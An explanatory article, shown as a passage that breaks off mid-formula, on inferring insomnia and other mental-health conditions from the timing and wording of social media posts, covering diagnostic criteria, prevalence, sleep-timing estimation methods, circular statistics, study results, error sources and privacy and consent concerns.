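# Inferring insomnia and other mental-health conditions from social media activity: methods, errors, privacy and consent

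## What insomnia is and what social media data show about a person

Software can estimate from a person's social media posts whether they sleep badly, are depressed or have another mental-health condition. It compares the times and words of the posts with those of people whose condition is known or presumed. This is a form of behavioural profiling, the automated processing of a person's recorded behaviour to predict something they have not stated. The resulting prediction about the person's health is inferred health data, whether or not it is true. Insomnia is a useful main case because sleeplessness seems to show up plainly as activity in the middle of the night.

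A person who posts at 3 a.m. may have insomnia, but the same timestamp could have other explanations. She may be working a night shift, caring for a newborn, or living on a late body clock and sleeping soundly from four until noon. She may be abroad, where it is mid-afternoon, or asleep, having scheduled the post the day before.

### What counts as insomnia disorder

A diagnosis of insomnia disorder requires more than being awake at night. Hertenstein, Danker-Hopfe and colleagues (2026), in *The prevalence of insomnia disorder in inpatient psychiatric care*, list the eight criteria of the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry. The person must be dissatisfied with the quantity or quality of their sleep and have trouble falling asleep, have trouble staying asleep, or wake too early. This must cause significant distress or impair work, study, social life or another important area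 of functioning. It must happen on at least three nights a week, for at least three months, and despite adequate opportunity for sleep. The last three criteria require that the complaint not be adequately explained by another sleep disorder, the effects of a substance, or a coexisting mental or medical condition.

The World Health Organization's current classification, the ICD-11, is similar but slightly looser on frequency, requiring symptoms "several times per week" (Spiegelhalder and Riemann, 2025, *Sleep disorders*). It has a separate diagnosis of short-term insomnia for cases under three months. The three-month threshold is partly a convention. In *Management of adult insomnia in Australia*, a joint statement of six Australian professional and health bodies, Sweetman, Putland and colleagues (2026) call it arbitrary in practice, since the underlying condition doesn't change at three months.

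Clinicians diagnose insomnia from what the patient reports and do not need an overnight sleep study. Even a perfect record of when a person was awake would not show whether they were dissatisfied with their sleep, whether it affected their day, or whether they had enough opportunity to sleep. If a person posts often enough, timestamps can help show how often the sleep problem occurs and how long it has lasted, but they provide little information about the other diagnostic criteria.

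Most of the other explanations for the 3 a.m. post do not meet all the criteria for insomnia. Sweetman and colleagues note that waking to look after someone at night is not insomnia, because the circumstances cause the waking. A person who stays up until three for pleasure and rises at seven for work has not allowed enough time for sleep. If this leads to excessive daytime sleepiness, the person can be diagnosed under the ICD-11 with insufficient sleep syndrome, which is classified among the disorders of sleepiness. The DSM-5 has no specific code for it, according to *Insufficient Sleep Syndrome* (2022).

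A late body clock is harder to distinguish from insomnia. People with delayed sleep–wake phase disorder cannot fall asleep or wake at the hours that school or work requires, but they sleep better and longer when they can choose their schedule. In *Delayed sleep–wake phase disorder and its related sleep behaviors*, Futenma, Takaesu and colleagues (2023) put its prevalence at 0.17 to 1.51% of the general population and about 3% of adolescents and young adults, and note that a larger number of people keep late hours without having a disorder. Even clinicians mistake the condition for insomnia, according to *Melatonin in Clinical Practice* (2026), and a person can have both. In one Norwegian survey that Futenma and colleagues cite, half the adolescents with a delayed sleep phase also met the criteria for insomnia.

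Night workers are a much bigger group. About 27% of the British workforce, some 8.7 million people, worked evening or night shifts in 2022, according to official figures quoted in *Associations between shift work patterns and sleep disturbance* (Li, Ray and colleagues, 2026). Some of them have shift-work disorder, in which a work schedule that overlaps with the usual hours of sleep causes insomnia or excessive sleepiness for at least three months. A meta-analysis of 29 studies found the disorder in 26.5% of shift workers, so most people who are awake at 3 a.m. because of their job do not have it.

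### How common it is

The best current estimate is that about one adult in eight has insomnia disorder. Van Straten, Weinreich and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence of Insomnia Disorder in the General Population*, pooled studies with true random samples and found a prevalence of 12.4% in those that used diagnostic interviews (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.8%). Self-report questions modelled on the DSM gave 16.3%, and studies with other questionnaires ranged from 7.5 to 32.3%. The estimate depends as much on the definition of insomnia as on the instrument. *Prevalence and associated factors of insomnia among adults in Anhui Province, China* (2026) cites a Norwegian cohort in which prevalence was 8.5% under the DSM-5 and 23.6% under the previous edition.

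Benjafield, Sert Kuniyoshi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Estimation of the global prevalence and burden of insomnia* that 852 million adults worldwide, or 16.2%, have insomnia. The figure deserves some caution because the first two authors work for the sleep-device company ResMed, and because the team found usable national estimates for only 31 of 237 countries and territories and filled in the rest largely from a single study.

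Insomnia symptoms without the disorder are far more common than the disorder itself. About a third of adults report some symptoms, according to the American Psychiatric Association's guide *What Are Sleep Disorders?* (2024). When Hertenstein and colleagues had trained clinicians interview 427 psychiatric inpatients in Germany and Switzerland, 30.4% had insomnia disorder and another 38.4% had symptoms that fell short of it. A guess that a stranger has trouble sleeping will therefore be right much more often than a guess that they have insomnia disorder, and researchers who study social media do not always make clear which of the two they are inferring.

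### Why it is a mental-health matter

Whether insomnia is a mental disorder depends on the diagnostic manual. The DSM-5 includes it. The ICD-10 listed one form under mental and behavioural disorders and another under diseases of the nervous system. The ICD-11 moved all sleep disorders into their own chapter because, as Spiegelhalder and Riemann explain, clinicians can rarely tell an "organic" case from a "nonorganic" one. Under both current manuals, a doctor can diagnose insomnia alongside another condition instead of treating it as only a symptom. Hertenstein and colleagues give the reasons: insomnia can occur without any mental disorder, often outlasts an episode of one, and treating it can improve the course of the other illness.

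Insomnia and depression overlap substantially, partly by definition. Sleep disturbance is one of the symptoms that count towards a depressive episode, as Hyndych, Koval and colleagues (2025) note in *Sleep and psychiatric disorders*. *Advances in the research of comorbid insomnia and depression* (2025) reports that about 66% of people with depression also have insomnia, while about 20% of people with insomnia show symptoms of depression.

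Insomnia also tends to precede depression. Hyndych and colleagues report that people with chronic insomnia have two to three times the usual risk of later depression, though they stress that each condition can influence the other. *Insomnia as a risk factor for the development of depression and anxiety* (2026), a Dutch study, found a weaker link. It followed 1,535 general-practice patients with insomnia and 1,502 matched controls for five years, and the odds of a recorded diagnosis or complaint of depression or anxiety were 1.53 times as high in the insomnia group. The difference may be partly because the study excluded anyone with documented psychological or social problems at the start and counted only what doctors recorded.

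A model built to detect insomnia may instead be detecting words associated with low mood. A correct guess about someone's sleep also gives some information about a condition such as depression, which the person may be more anxious to keep private.

### What a person leaves behind

The most obvious source of information about a person is the words of their posts. Another is metadata, meaning data about a post other than its content. In *Characterizing Sleep Issues Using Twitter*, McIver, Hawkins and colleagues (2015) could use Twitter's public interface to collect the time of each post and sometimes its location, as well as the account's time zone, age, and numbers of friends and followers.

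Contacts are a third source, which the person only partly controls because friends also post about them. In one public tweet collected for *I can't get no sleep* (Jamison-Powell, Linehan and colleagues, 2012), a friend asked, "Is the insomnia still hanging around?", publicly revealing someone else's health problem.

Social media use also includes passive activity, such as opening the app, scrolling, pausing over a video, and reading without replying. The platform can log this activity, but outsiders cannot see most of it. This matters particularly for sleep, because someone who lies awake until 4 a.m. reading other people's posts leaves no public trace of it. An outside researcher and the platform may therefore hold very different records of the same night.

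All these traces can disclose a condition or be used to infer one. A person who writes "my insomnia is back" is disclosing it, whereas inference uses material in which the person has not said they have it. Disclosures can be unreliable because people may use the word loosely. Jamison-Powell and colleagues observed that people use "insomnia" for a single sleepless night, and one user in their sample scolded another for claiming it ("U're the person who sleeps A LOT!"). An inference can be wrong about someone who has never raised the subject and does not know that anyone has made a guess.

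### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, here people with and without a condition. It uses features, which are measurable properties of each person's data, such as the share of posts made after midnight or the frequency of sad words. For training, each person also needs a yes-or-no label for the condition. Training adjusts the classifier so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers then run the classifier on people whose data were not used in training and count how often it classifies them correctly.

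Sakib, Mukta and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insomnia From Social Media Posts*, used people's disclosures of insomnia to train a model to infer it. They searched Twitter for words such as "insomnia" and "sleepless", reviewed the accounts manually, and labelled people "Insomnia Yes" if they repeatedly described their own sleeplessness. They then deleted the telltale words from the tweets so that the model had to rely on other cues. Such a model can score a person who has never mentioned sleep.

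Such labels are proxies, or stand-ins for a diagnosis. The ground truth, the independent measure used to check a prediction, would be a clinical interview or a validated questionnaire. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, argue that much of the field relies on proxies with poor or unknown validity, such as membership of a depression forum or the statement "I have depression". They acknowledge that researchers use proxies because interviewing thousands of people costs a great deal and collecting their posts costs little. But if the same proxy supplies both the training and test labels, a high score shows only that the model can reproduce the proxy.

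The questionnaires and interviews used as ground truth are themselves imperfect. Shani and Stade warn that depression questionnaires may pick up general distress or anxiety. Interview results also vary. Hertenstein and colleagues used one protocol and specially trained interviewers at six hospitals, yet the share of patients found to have insomnia disorder ranged from 10.0% to 46.9% across the hospitals. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the hospitals' patients, but it is wide enough to suggest that no classifier could agree perfectly with clinicians.

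Researchers report success in several ways that are easy to confuse. Most classifiers produce a score, and whoever uses the classifier chooses the threshold above which a person is flagged. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who are flagged at that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition who are flagged. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. To judge how likely a flag is to be correct, a flagged person needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who have the condition. It falls as the condition becomes rarer, even if sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay the same.

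The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can have a high AUC and still have a low positive predictive value. When the outcome is a quantity, such as hours of sleep or a questionnaire score, researchers often report variance explained, or R², which is the share of the variation between people that a predictor accounts for. In a large sample, a predictor can be statistically significant and still account for almost none of that variation.

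### From counting words to language models

In 2012, Jamison-Powell and colleagues published one of the first detailed studies of insomnia on Twitter. They did not try to predict anything. They collected every tweet they could find over 24 hours that contained the word "insomnia", removed retweets and other unsuitable material, and kept 18,901. They compared these with 17,532 tweets on any subject, using LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that counts words by category. For example, "I hate having insomnia" scores 25% for negative emotion because one of its four words, "hate", is in that category.

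On average, 3.13% of the words in the insomnia tweets were negative, against 1.35% in the others. Words about time made up 4.41%, against 2.49%, and health words were about twice as frequent even after the team had removed "insomnia" from the dictionary. But individual tweets varied far more than these averages differed, and 8% of the insomnia tweets consisted only of the word "insomnia", with at most some punctuation or an emoticon. The team also knew that the program would score "My insomnia is back – oh great" as positive, so they read 749 of the tweets themselves. They found people venting, comparing remedies, blaming the internet and reporting the hour ("Damn its 3am. Insomnia"), and took this as strong evidence that people disclose sleep problems in public. They had no means of checking whether any of the writers had insomnia disorder.

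Within a decade, other researchers had moved on to prediction. Some trained classifiers on short word sequences in Spanish tweets about insomnia. By 2021, Sakib and colleagues had combined LIWC with BERT, a language model that represents each word according to the words around it and so captures some of the context that word counts miss. People can use later large language models without building a classifier. Anyone can paste a stranger's posts into a chatbot and ask how that person sleeps, without collecting labels or checking the answer.

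## Estimating when someone sleeps from the times of their posts

A researcher can estimate when a person sleeps from the times of their posts alone. People don't post while asleep, so over many days their posts become less frequent at about the same hours, and the simplest explanation is that they spend those hours in bed. *The rhythms of the night*, a study of the spring 2020 lockdown, reviews research on YouTube, Twitter, Foursquare, Wikipedia and other platforms, all of which show a substantial fall in activity at night. Applying this to one person is harder, because people also stop posting when they are watching a film or have nothing to say.

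### Finding the quiet hours

The analyst converts the time of each post, usually recorded in coordinated universal time (UTC), to the person's local time. A post stamped 03:00 UTC went out at noon in Tokyo, but at 10 p.m. the previous day in New York in winter. The analyst then combines the posts from all days, counts them by time of day, finds the stretch with the fewest, and assumes the person is asleep during that stretch.

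One way to estimate when someone sleeps is to find the five consecutive hours with the fewest posts. Sleep researchers call this measure L5 and already use it with motion sensors. Reid, Rojo-Wissar and colleagues applied it to tweets in *YeeZzzy does it* (2025). They moved a five-hour window around the clock one hour at a time, letting it run past midnight so that a lull from 22:00 to 03:00 wouldn't be split in two. L5 is easy to compute, but the window is always five hours long, however long the person sleeps. The method also produces a window for someone who posts at random hours and has no real lull.

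Chen, Seo and colleagues (2018), in *Framework for estimating sleep timing from digital footprints*, paired the last tweet before bedtime with the first after waking and took the point halfway between them. If someone's last tweet is at 23:30 and the next is at 07:30, the midpoint is 03:30. The estimate of the person's habitual sleep time is the median of these midpoints, meaning the middle one when they are in order. Using the median limits the effect of one unusual night. If five nights give midpoints of 03:00, 03:15, 03:30, 03:45 and, after a party, 06:30, the mean is 04:00 but the median is 03:30.

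A midpoint gives the timing of sleep but not its length. Someone silent from 23:30 to 07:30 has the same midpoint as someone silent from 01:30 to 05:30, although the first may have slept for nearly eight hours and the second for less than four. The method is therefore poorly suited to insomnia, where the length of sleep matters more than its midpoint. Chen and colleagues found that their estimates differed between users in different countries, as one would hope, but they had not compared them with anyone's actual sleep and wrote that "validation is still required prior to actual applications".

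The wording of posts can also help to estimate when someone sleeps. Yoshida and colleagues measured "pseudo-sleeping time", the interval between a tweet that amounted to "good night" and the next that amounted to "good morning". Meyerson, Fineberg and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Bedtimes of Reddit Users*, object that nobody had tested whether this measure matched real sleep. The method also works only for people who announce their bedtime.

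A few people post logs from sleep trackers, which are closer to a measurement of sleep than the times of ordinary posts. In *#Sleep_as_Android*, Akbar and Weber (2016) collected tweets that a sleep-tracking app had generated automatically, showing when the user started and stopped tracking. After discarding logs shorter than two hours or longer than twelve, they had 33,094 nights from 815 users, averaging about six and a quarter hours' sleep. National averages were close to those from other sleep trackers. But 44% of the users were in Japan, and they suspected that people who share such logs sleep more normally than most. Movement trackers are also less accurate for poor sleepers, because they tend to record lying awake quietly as sleep.

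### Averaging times on a clock

Averaging clock times requires special arithmetic because 23:59 is only a minute before 00:00. If a person posts at 23:00, 01:00 and 03:00, the ordinary mean is (23 + 1 + 3) ÷ 3 = 9, or 09:00, six hours after the last post. Similarly, an analyst who averages 23:30 and 07:30 without accounting for the dates gets a midpoint of 15:30 instead of 03:30.

Circular statistics avoids this by treating each time as a direction on a 24-hour dial. Each hour is worth 15 degrees, so a time of h hours becomes an angle:

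θ = 15° × h

The analyst averages the sines of the angles, averages the cosines, and finds the direction in which the two averages point:

mean angle = atan2(average sine, average cosine)

Here atan2 is a form of the inverse tangent that keeps track of which quarter of the dial the answer is in. If the result is negative, the analyst adds 360°. Dividing by 15 then turns it back into hours. For the three posts above, the figures are:

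| Time | Angle | Sine | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | 345° | −0.259 | 0.966 |
| 01:00 | 15° | 0.259 | 0.966 |
| 03:00 | 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Average | | 0.236 | 0.880 |

The averages give an angle of 15°, or 01:00, the middle of the three posting times. Meyerson and colleagues used this circular mean for people who reported more than one bedtime.

The same two averages can be used to measure how tightly the times cluster. The square root of the sum of their squares, called the mean resultant length, is 1 if every post falls at the same time and 0 if the directions cancel out. For the three night-time posts it is 0.91.

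Someone who posts equally often at midday and midnight scores 0 and has no circular mean. The mean becomes 05:30 if their midday posts move to 11:00, and 18:30 if they move to 13:00. A small change of habit therefore shifts the average from early morning to early evening, though the person posts at neither time. A single average can be badly misleading for anyone who posts in two separate bursts, so it is better to look at the whole daily curve.

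### How close the estimates come

Meyerson and colleagues built their estimate on that curve and checked it against the bedtimes people reported. They advertised for volunteers on Reddit but found too few, so they also searched for old threads in which users had asked one another when they went to bed. They ended up with nearly 2.2 million timestamps and 159 people whose bedtime and time zone they knew, 42 of them recruited and 117 from public posts.

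They divided the day into 96 intervals of 15 minutes and calculated the share of each person's posts in each interval. Then they aligned everyone's curves by reported bedtime instead of by the clock, so that differences in bedtime wouldn't obscure the drop in posting during sleep. In the combined curve, posting was roughly constant by day and began to fall 45 minutes before bedtime. It reached its lowest point, 87% below the daytime rate, 4.75 hours after bedtime and returned to normal 10.25 hours after bedtime.

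To estimate a new person's bedtime, the program shifts this standard curve around the clock in 15-minute steps and picks the position that best matches the person's own posts. This gives the person's usual bedtime, not their bedtime on a particular night. As Meyerson and colleagues point out, a user who stops posting may be awake and doing something else, and only the pattern across many nights is informative. But insomnia can vary greatly from night to night, and a usual bedtime averages out that variation.

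The estimate was within one hour of the reported bedtime for 56.6% of people and within two hours for 80.5%. The correlation between estimated and reported bedtimes was 0.61, and it held up when the team tested the model on people it had not been fitted to. A random forest, a general-purpose machine-learning method, had a correlation of 0.47. The correlation is more informative than the percentages because most people go to bed around midnight, so guessing midnight for everyone would also often be right to within an hour or two.

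Some of the error may come from the reported bedtimes, because people don't report their own sleep precisely. Meyerson and colleagues cite a correlation of just 0.47 between the hours people say they sleep and the hours recorded in a sleep laboratory.

But the test was also easier than real use would be. The team excluded anyone whose bedtime was more than two standard deviations from the average of 11:47 p.m., which left out people with the most unusual hours, presumably including some night workers. The minimum was 250 posts, but the 159 people had written about 13,700 each on average, compared with about 2,700 for the other 51,372 users to whom the team applied the model. Nobody checked the estimates for those other users individually, but they looked plausible as a group. Their average bedtime in the United States was 12:02 a.m., 22 minutes later than in a national survey.

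A bedtime also doesn't show how long someone took to fall asleep. A person with insomnia may go to bed at eleven and fall asleep at two. If they put their phone away at eleven, the times of their posts will look like those of someone who fell asleep at once.

### What throws the estimate off

A wrong time zone is the most damaging error because it shifts the whole estimated sleep period. If a woman in Los Angeles sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00 but her profile lists London, she will appear to sleep from 07:00 to 15:00, like a night worker. If an analyst guesses an unknown time zone by assuming that a user's quiet hours fall at night, everyone will appear to sleep at night, and the analyst will miss people with unusual hours.

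Finding the time zone has also become harder. Twitter stopped publishing users' time zones in 2015 for privacy reasons, according to Linnell, Alshaabi and colleagues (2020), in *The sleep loss insult of Spring Daylight Savings in the US*. Researchers must now rely on the location in a person's profile, which few people update when they travel, so a fortnight abroad can look like a fortnight of disturbed nights. Meyerson and colleagues could include only people who had stated where they lived, either publicly or in the team's survey.

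Linnell and colleagues note that people often read, like and click after their last post of the evening and before their first of the morning. This silent use makes the quiet period longer than the person's sleep, and the error is likely to be largest for someone who lies awake scrolling. Doctors often advise poor sleepers to avoid screens before bed, and a person who takes the advice stops posting earlier without necessarily falling asleep any earlier. Reid and colleagues mention this as a possible source of bias.

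Scheduled posts can make a person appear awake when they were asleep. Under Chen and colleagues' method, a single post queued for 05:00 would make the night's sleep appear to end early. Meyerson and colleagues filtered out likely bots by looking for accounts that posted nine or more times in one minute, accounts that sent at least 2% of their posts at exactly the same minute of the day, and names containing "bot" or "auto". These rules catch crude automation but probably miss a person who queues a couple of posts a week.

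If someone has posted only a few dozen times, some five-hour stretch will be nearly empty by chance, and the analyst cannot tell that gap from sleep. Reid and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish the minimum amount of data for a reliable estimate. They also note that a model may need to allow for people who sleep twice a day, as in cultures with a siesta.

Other people also influence when someone posts. *Birds of a schedule flock together* (2022) compared 5,066 active Twitter users with nearly 425,000 of their followers and the accounts they followed. Users' daily rhythms were more similar to those of the accounts they followed than to those of their followers. The study attributes this to peer influence, which seems plausible, since people reply when there is something to reply to. They may also choose to follow people who keep similar hours. In either case, posting late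 partly reflects who else is online. But posting times also reflect a person's own bedtime, since the lull in the Reddit data came later for people who reported later bedtimes.

### Counties, cities and clock changes

Many of these errors matter less when researchers study a population. One person watching a film or taking a flight has little effect on an average over thousands of people, but averaging does not remove an error that shifts everyone's estimate in the same direction.

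Leypunskiy, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Geographically Resolved Rhythms in Twitter Use Reveal Social Pressures on Daily Activity Patterns*, drew daily activity curves for more than 1,500 US counties. They counted geotagged tweets, which carry the location they were sent from, in 15-minute intervals. The tweets were from 2012 and 2013 and came from about 246,000 people. Counties with longer night-time lulls in tweeting tended to have more people who reported enough sleep in conventional surveys, which is some evidence that the lull reflects sleep.

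The lull also came later at weekends, by about 75 minutes on average, according to PBS's *Scientists Track "Social Jet Lag" Sleeping Habits With Twitter Data*. The team called this "Twitter social jet lag", after the mismatch between the hours people keep for work or school and those they keep when free. In most counties it was largest in February and smallest in June or July. School holidays explained more of this seasonal change than daylight did, which the researchers had not expected. An earlier study, *Measuring Social Jetlag in Twitter Data* (2016), used almost 1.5 million observations of over 200,000 users and estimated that wake-up times differed between weekdays and Sundays by one to more than two hours, depending on the time of year.

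Michael Rust, a senior researcher on the county study, told PBS that such data can show only the average activity of a county. The data are also hard to reproduce, because Twitter's apps no longer attach locations by default as they did in those years, and people have since moved from describing their day to sharing news. UChicago Medicine conceded in *Twitter use influenced by social schedules, not changing seasons and daylight* that Twitter "may not be the best proxy for sleep schedules today".

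Linnell and colleagues used the start of daylight saving time, when American clocks jump from 2 to 3 a.m. on a Sunday in March, as a natural experiment. They took a 10% sample of public tweets from 2011 to 2014 and compared that Sunday and the following Monday with the same days in the previous four weeks. Posting peaked later than usual on Sunday evening, by about 45 minutes in the first version of the paper and by 15 to 30 minutes in the revised version. By Monday morning, posting had returned to its usual timing. People had apparently stayed up later by the clock but got up at the normal time, which shortened their night.

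The team measured a shorter opportunity for sleep and inferred the lost sleep from it. Television complicated this measurement, because the evening peak in posting depends partly on what is being broadcast. On Super Bowl Sunday, which the team left out of the comparison, posting peaked at about 9 p.m. Eastern Time across the country, regardless of local time. The Academy Awards fell on one of the comparison Sundays in each year.

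Zhou, Constantinides and colleagues compared the times of Reddit posts with sleep recorded by smartwatches (*How Circadian Rhythms Extracted From Social Media Relate to Physical Activity and Sleep*, 2023). They collected 5.5 million posts from 18 large cities and watch readings from about 233,000 people in the same cities. People spent longer in bed in cities where posting fell steeply at night and rose steeply in the morning. Three measures of posting rhythm, together with the city's economic output, accounted for about 77% of the variation between cities in time in bed.

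That is a strong result, but it rests on only 18 data points, which is few for a model with four predictors chosen by a program from a longer list. The Reddit users and the watch wearers were also largely different people. The team saw this as a strength, because a link between two separate groups must reflect something about the city, but it also means that nobody compared individuals' posts with their own sleep.

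The most recent study of this kind shows how easily a population measure can pick up something other than poor sleep. In *Sleepless in America*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the share of each state's geotagged tweets posted between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. during the pandemic. They called a night "disturbed" if that share was above the state's average for the same month in 2017 and 2018. By that rule, roughly half of all nights in an ordinary year would count as disturbed. Across all the tweets analysed, the night-time share was slightly lower during the pandemic (18.0%) than before it (19.9%).

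In Minnesota the share rose from 16.3% in 2017 to 24.7% in late May 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were presumably awake because they were out in the street or following the news. Gong and colleagues say that night-time posting does not directly measure insomnia or poor sleep in individuals. They use "sleeplessness" in the much broader sense of a population being awake at night.

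### Following a single account

When estimating one person's sleep, the analyst can't average out errors across many users and must first establish who wrote the posts. *What Donald Trump's tweets reveal about his sleeping patterns* (Murugesu, 2017) reports how Till Roenneberg, a chronobiologist in Munich, handled this problem with 12,000 tweets from a politician's account that staff also used. Roenneberg separated the tweets by device. Those from work computers followed office hours, and those from an iPhone showed no seasonal pattern, which he took as a sign of several users. Those from an Android phone clustered in the early morning and late evening and shifted with sunrise and sunset, so he attributed them to one person and used only those tweets to look for quiet hours.

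Roenneberg's reasoning is a little circular, because he chose a device whose rhythm looked like one person's and then read that person's rhythm from it. But other observers had also concluded, from the tone of the tweets, that one person was using the device. The method became much harder to apply once the account's owner changed to an iPhone. Roenneberg also allowed a fixed 15 minutes for falling asleep and 15 for waking up, which fits a good sleeper but would be wrong for many people with insomnia.

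Reid and colleagues tried to identify individual disturbed nights. They downloaded 1,868 tweets by one celebrity, covering 258 days between April 2018 and November 2020, converted the times to local time, and found the L5 window. They classed any tweet inside that window as "nocturnal". For each day they counted the nocturnal tweets from the night before and from the previous seven nights. They used LIWC, the word-counting program, to score the emotional language of the daytime tweets, and tested whether the scores varied with the number of nocturnal tweets, allowing for the hour, the month and the length of each tweet.

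Any member of the public could obtain everything the procedure needs, which makes the question of consent pressing, but the procedure hasn't been tested as a measure of sleep. A tweet at an hour when the person is usually silent shows that they were probably awake, but not why or for how long. They could have slept just as badly on a night without tweets. On most days in the period, there were no tweets to analyse.

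Reid and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. As a next step, they propose comparing the quiet hours in someone's posts with recordings from a motion sensor worn around the clock. They expect that adding other data, such as app use and when a phone's screen is off, would make the estimates much more precise. They also suggest letting users hide the times of their posts as a simple protection. That would stop an outsider from using any of these methods, but the platform would still have the timestamps.

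## What late-night posting says about sleep and mental health

An analyst who knows a person's time zone and has plenty of their posts can tell from frequent activity at 2 a.m. that the person is often awake at that hour. Several teams have studied how much this also reveals about someone's sleep or mental health, and when they have found a link, it has usually been weak.

### People who tweet that they can't sleep

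McIver and colleagues compared the posting times of Twitter users who complained of sleeplessness with those of users who didn't. From January to April 2014, their program searched every 15 minutes for phrases such as "can't sleep", "insomnia" and "#teamnosleep", and for sleeping aids such as Ambien and melatonin. It collected 2.8 million tweets, too many to check, so McIver read the most recent ones and picked 1,000 users who seemed to be ordinary people in the United States writing about themselves. McIver accepted tweets such as "Just took my Ambien, hope I can sleep tonight", but not tweets about a friend's prescription. For comparison, the team chose 1,000 similar users who had mentioned none of the search terms in the previous ten days. Some accounts then closed or went private, leaving 896 people in the sleep group and 934 in the comparison group.

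Where possible, the team collected at least ten days of tweets from each person. The sleep group posted 16.8% of its tweets between midnight and 6 a.m., compared with 12.1% for the comparison group. The difference was larger between 6 a.m. and noon, when the sleep group posted 16.3% of its tweets and the comparison group posted 22.5%. People who simply go to bed late and get up late would produce the same pattern.

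McIver and colleagues took the night-time difference as a sign that they had picked the right people, since most good sleepers are asleep at those hours. This reasoning is partly circular, because people presumably tweet "can't sleep" mostly at night, so a search for those words tends to find people who tweet at night. The search also misses anyone with insomnia who stays off their phone.

The team did not measure anyone's sleep, and it acknowledged that it could not be sure the sleep group had a sleep problem and could not rule out night work. Some of the comparison group may have had insomnia without mentioning it for ten days. The clock times cover only part of each group, because only 76.8% of the sleep group and 64.0% of the comparison group had given a time zone.

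Even if the groups had consisted of people with and without insomnia disorder, one night-time post would be weak evidence of the disorder. Among 1,000 adults, about 124 would have it, according to the best estimate of its prevalence. If one post were picked at random from each adult, about 21 of the 124 posts by people with insomnia and about 106 of the 876 posts by everyone else would fall between midnight and 6 a.m. About 16% of the night-time posters (21 of 127) would therefore have insomnia, compared with 12% of all the adults.

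McIver and colleagues also paid workers to rate the tone of 20 tweets from each person, and the sleep group's tweets were rated more negative. The researchers suggested that this group might have "some type of psychosocial disorder". That goes well beyond the evidence, especially because the 20 tweets from each person in the sleep group included the complaint about sleep that had put them in it.

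### Depression and the definition of night

In research on depression, the result depends heavily on which hours count as night. *Detecting Signs of Depression in Tweets in Spanish* reports that users with signs of depression tweeted less than others overall but were more active at night, and attributes this to insomnia.

*Depression alters the circadian pattern of online activity* (ten Thij, Bathina and colleagues, 2020), a larger study of English-language tweets, found a different pattern. It covered 688 people who had tweeted that they had been diagnosed with depression and 8,791 random users. The group reporting depression was about 10% more active than the other group from 7 p.m. to midnight, but 27% less active from 3 to 6 a.m. Activity in both groups rose and fell at the same hours, so there was no sign that the group reporting depression kept a later schedule. The team could not verify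 the diagnoses, and some people may have recovered before they wrote many of the tweets.

Some earlier studies counted everything from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. as night. With a window that wide, extra posting in the evening can outweigh reduced posting before dawn. People with depression then appear to post more at night, even if they post less than others at 4 a.m. Depression models that use an "insomnia index", which compares night-time and daytime posting, can have the same problem.

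### The Bristol cohort

A team led from the University of Bristol studied people who, unlike those in these studies, had agreed to take part and had filled in validated questionnaires. They belonged to the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, also known as Children of the 90s, which has followed families from the Bristol area for over three decades. A total of 623 participants let the cohort study link their Twitter accounts to their records. The researchers who did the analysis received the hour of each tweet but not its text, to protect the participants' identities.

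In *Active night-time tweeting is associated with meaningfully lower mental wellbeing*, Joinson, Haworth and colleagues (2025) used five questionnaires sent out between April 2020 and May 2022. They included anyone who had completed at least one questionnaire and had tweeted in the two weeks before it, which gave them 310 people, 824 completed questionnaires and 18,288 tweets. For each questionnaire, they calculated the circular mean of the person's posting times over those two weeks. They tested whether this average predicted wellbeing (scored from 14 to 70), anxiety (0 to 21) and depressive symptoms (0 to 26).

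To allow for the circular clock, the team converted the average hour to an angle θ and fitted a curve of this form:

score = a + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ + b₃ cos 2θ + b₄ sin 2θ

The terms in θ let the score rise and fall once in 24 hours. The terms in 2θ add a 12-hour cycle, so that the curve can have a second peak or a sharper dip. The model also allowed for repeated answers from the same person and for differences between the questionnaires. After adjustment for sex and generation, the average posting hour explained very little of the variation in any of the three scores:

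| Outcome | Variance explained (R²) | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 1.9% | 0.14 |
| Anxiety symptoms | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.2% | 0.04 |

The model predicted the highest wellbeing, 52.5 points, for people whose average posting time was about 18:50, and the lowest, 45.0, for an average of 02:20. People with averages between 23:00 and 05:00 generally scored about four to eight points lower on wellbeing than people with daytime averages. They also scored one or two points higher on anxiety, less than the four-point difference that earlier researchers considered clinically important. There was no strong evidence that depressive symptoms varied with average posting time.

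The average posting hour is an unreliable measure for many of these people, because the median participant posted only five tweets in the two weeks. Someone who tweets once at 9 p.m. and once at 7 a.m. has an average posting time of 2 a.m., although they may have slept soundly in between. The team gave less weight to people with few tweets, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### What 1.9% means for one person

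Each correlation in the table is the square root of the variance explained, so for wellbeing it is √0.019, or about 0.14. It compares people's actual scores with the scores the model predicts from their posting hours, and would be 1 if the predictions were perfect and 0 if they were useless.

With a correlation of 0.14, knowing a person's posting hours hardly improves a guess about their wellbeing. The typical error is multiplied by √(1 − R²), which here is √0.981, or about 0.99. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of ten points, guessing the average for everybody would typically be wrong by ten points, and using posting hours as well would reduce that to 9.9.

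If scores follow a bell curve, this correlation means that using posting hours to guess which of two randomly chosen people has higher wellbeing would give the right answer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For depressive symptoms, the figure is about 51%.

It may seem odd that a gap of four to eight points can go with so little variance explained. The reason is that most participants had daytime averages, and R² depends on how many people are in each group as well as on how far apart the groups are. If a share *p* of people post at night and score *d* points lower on average, the variance that this difference accounts for is:

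p × (1 − p) × d²

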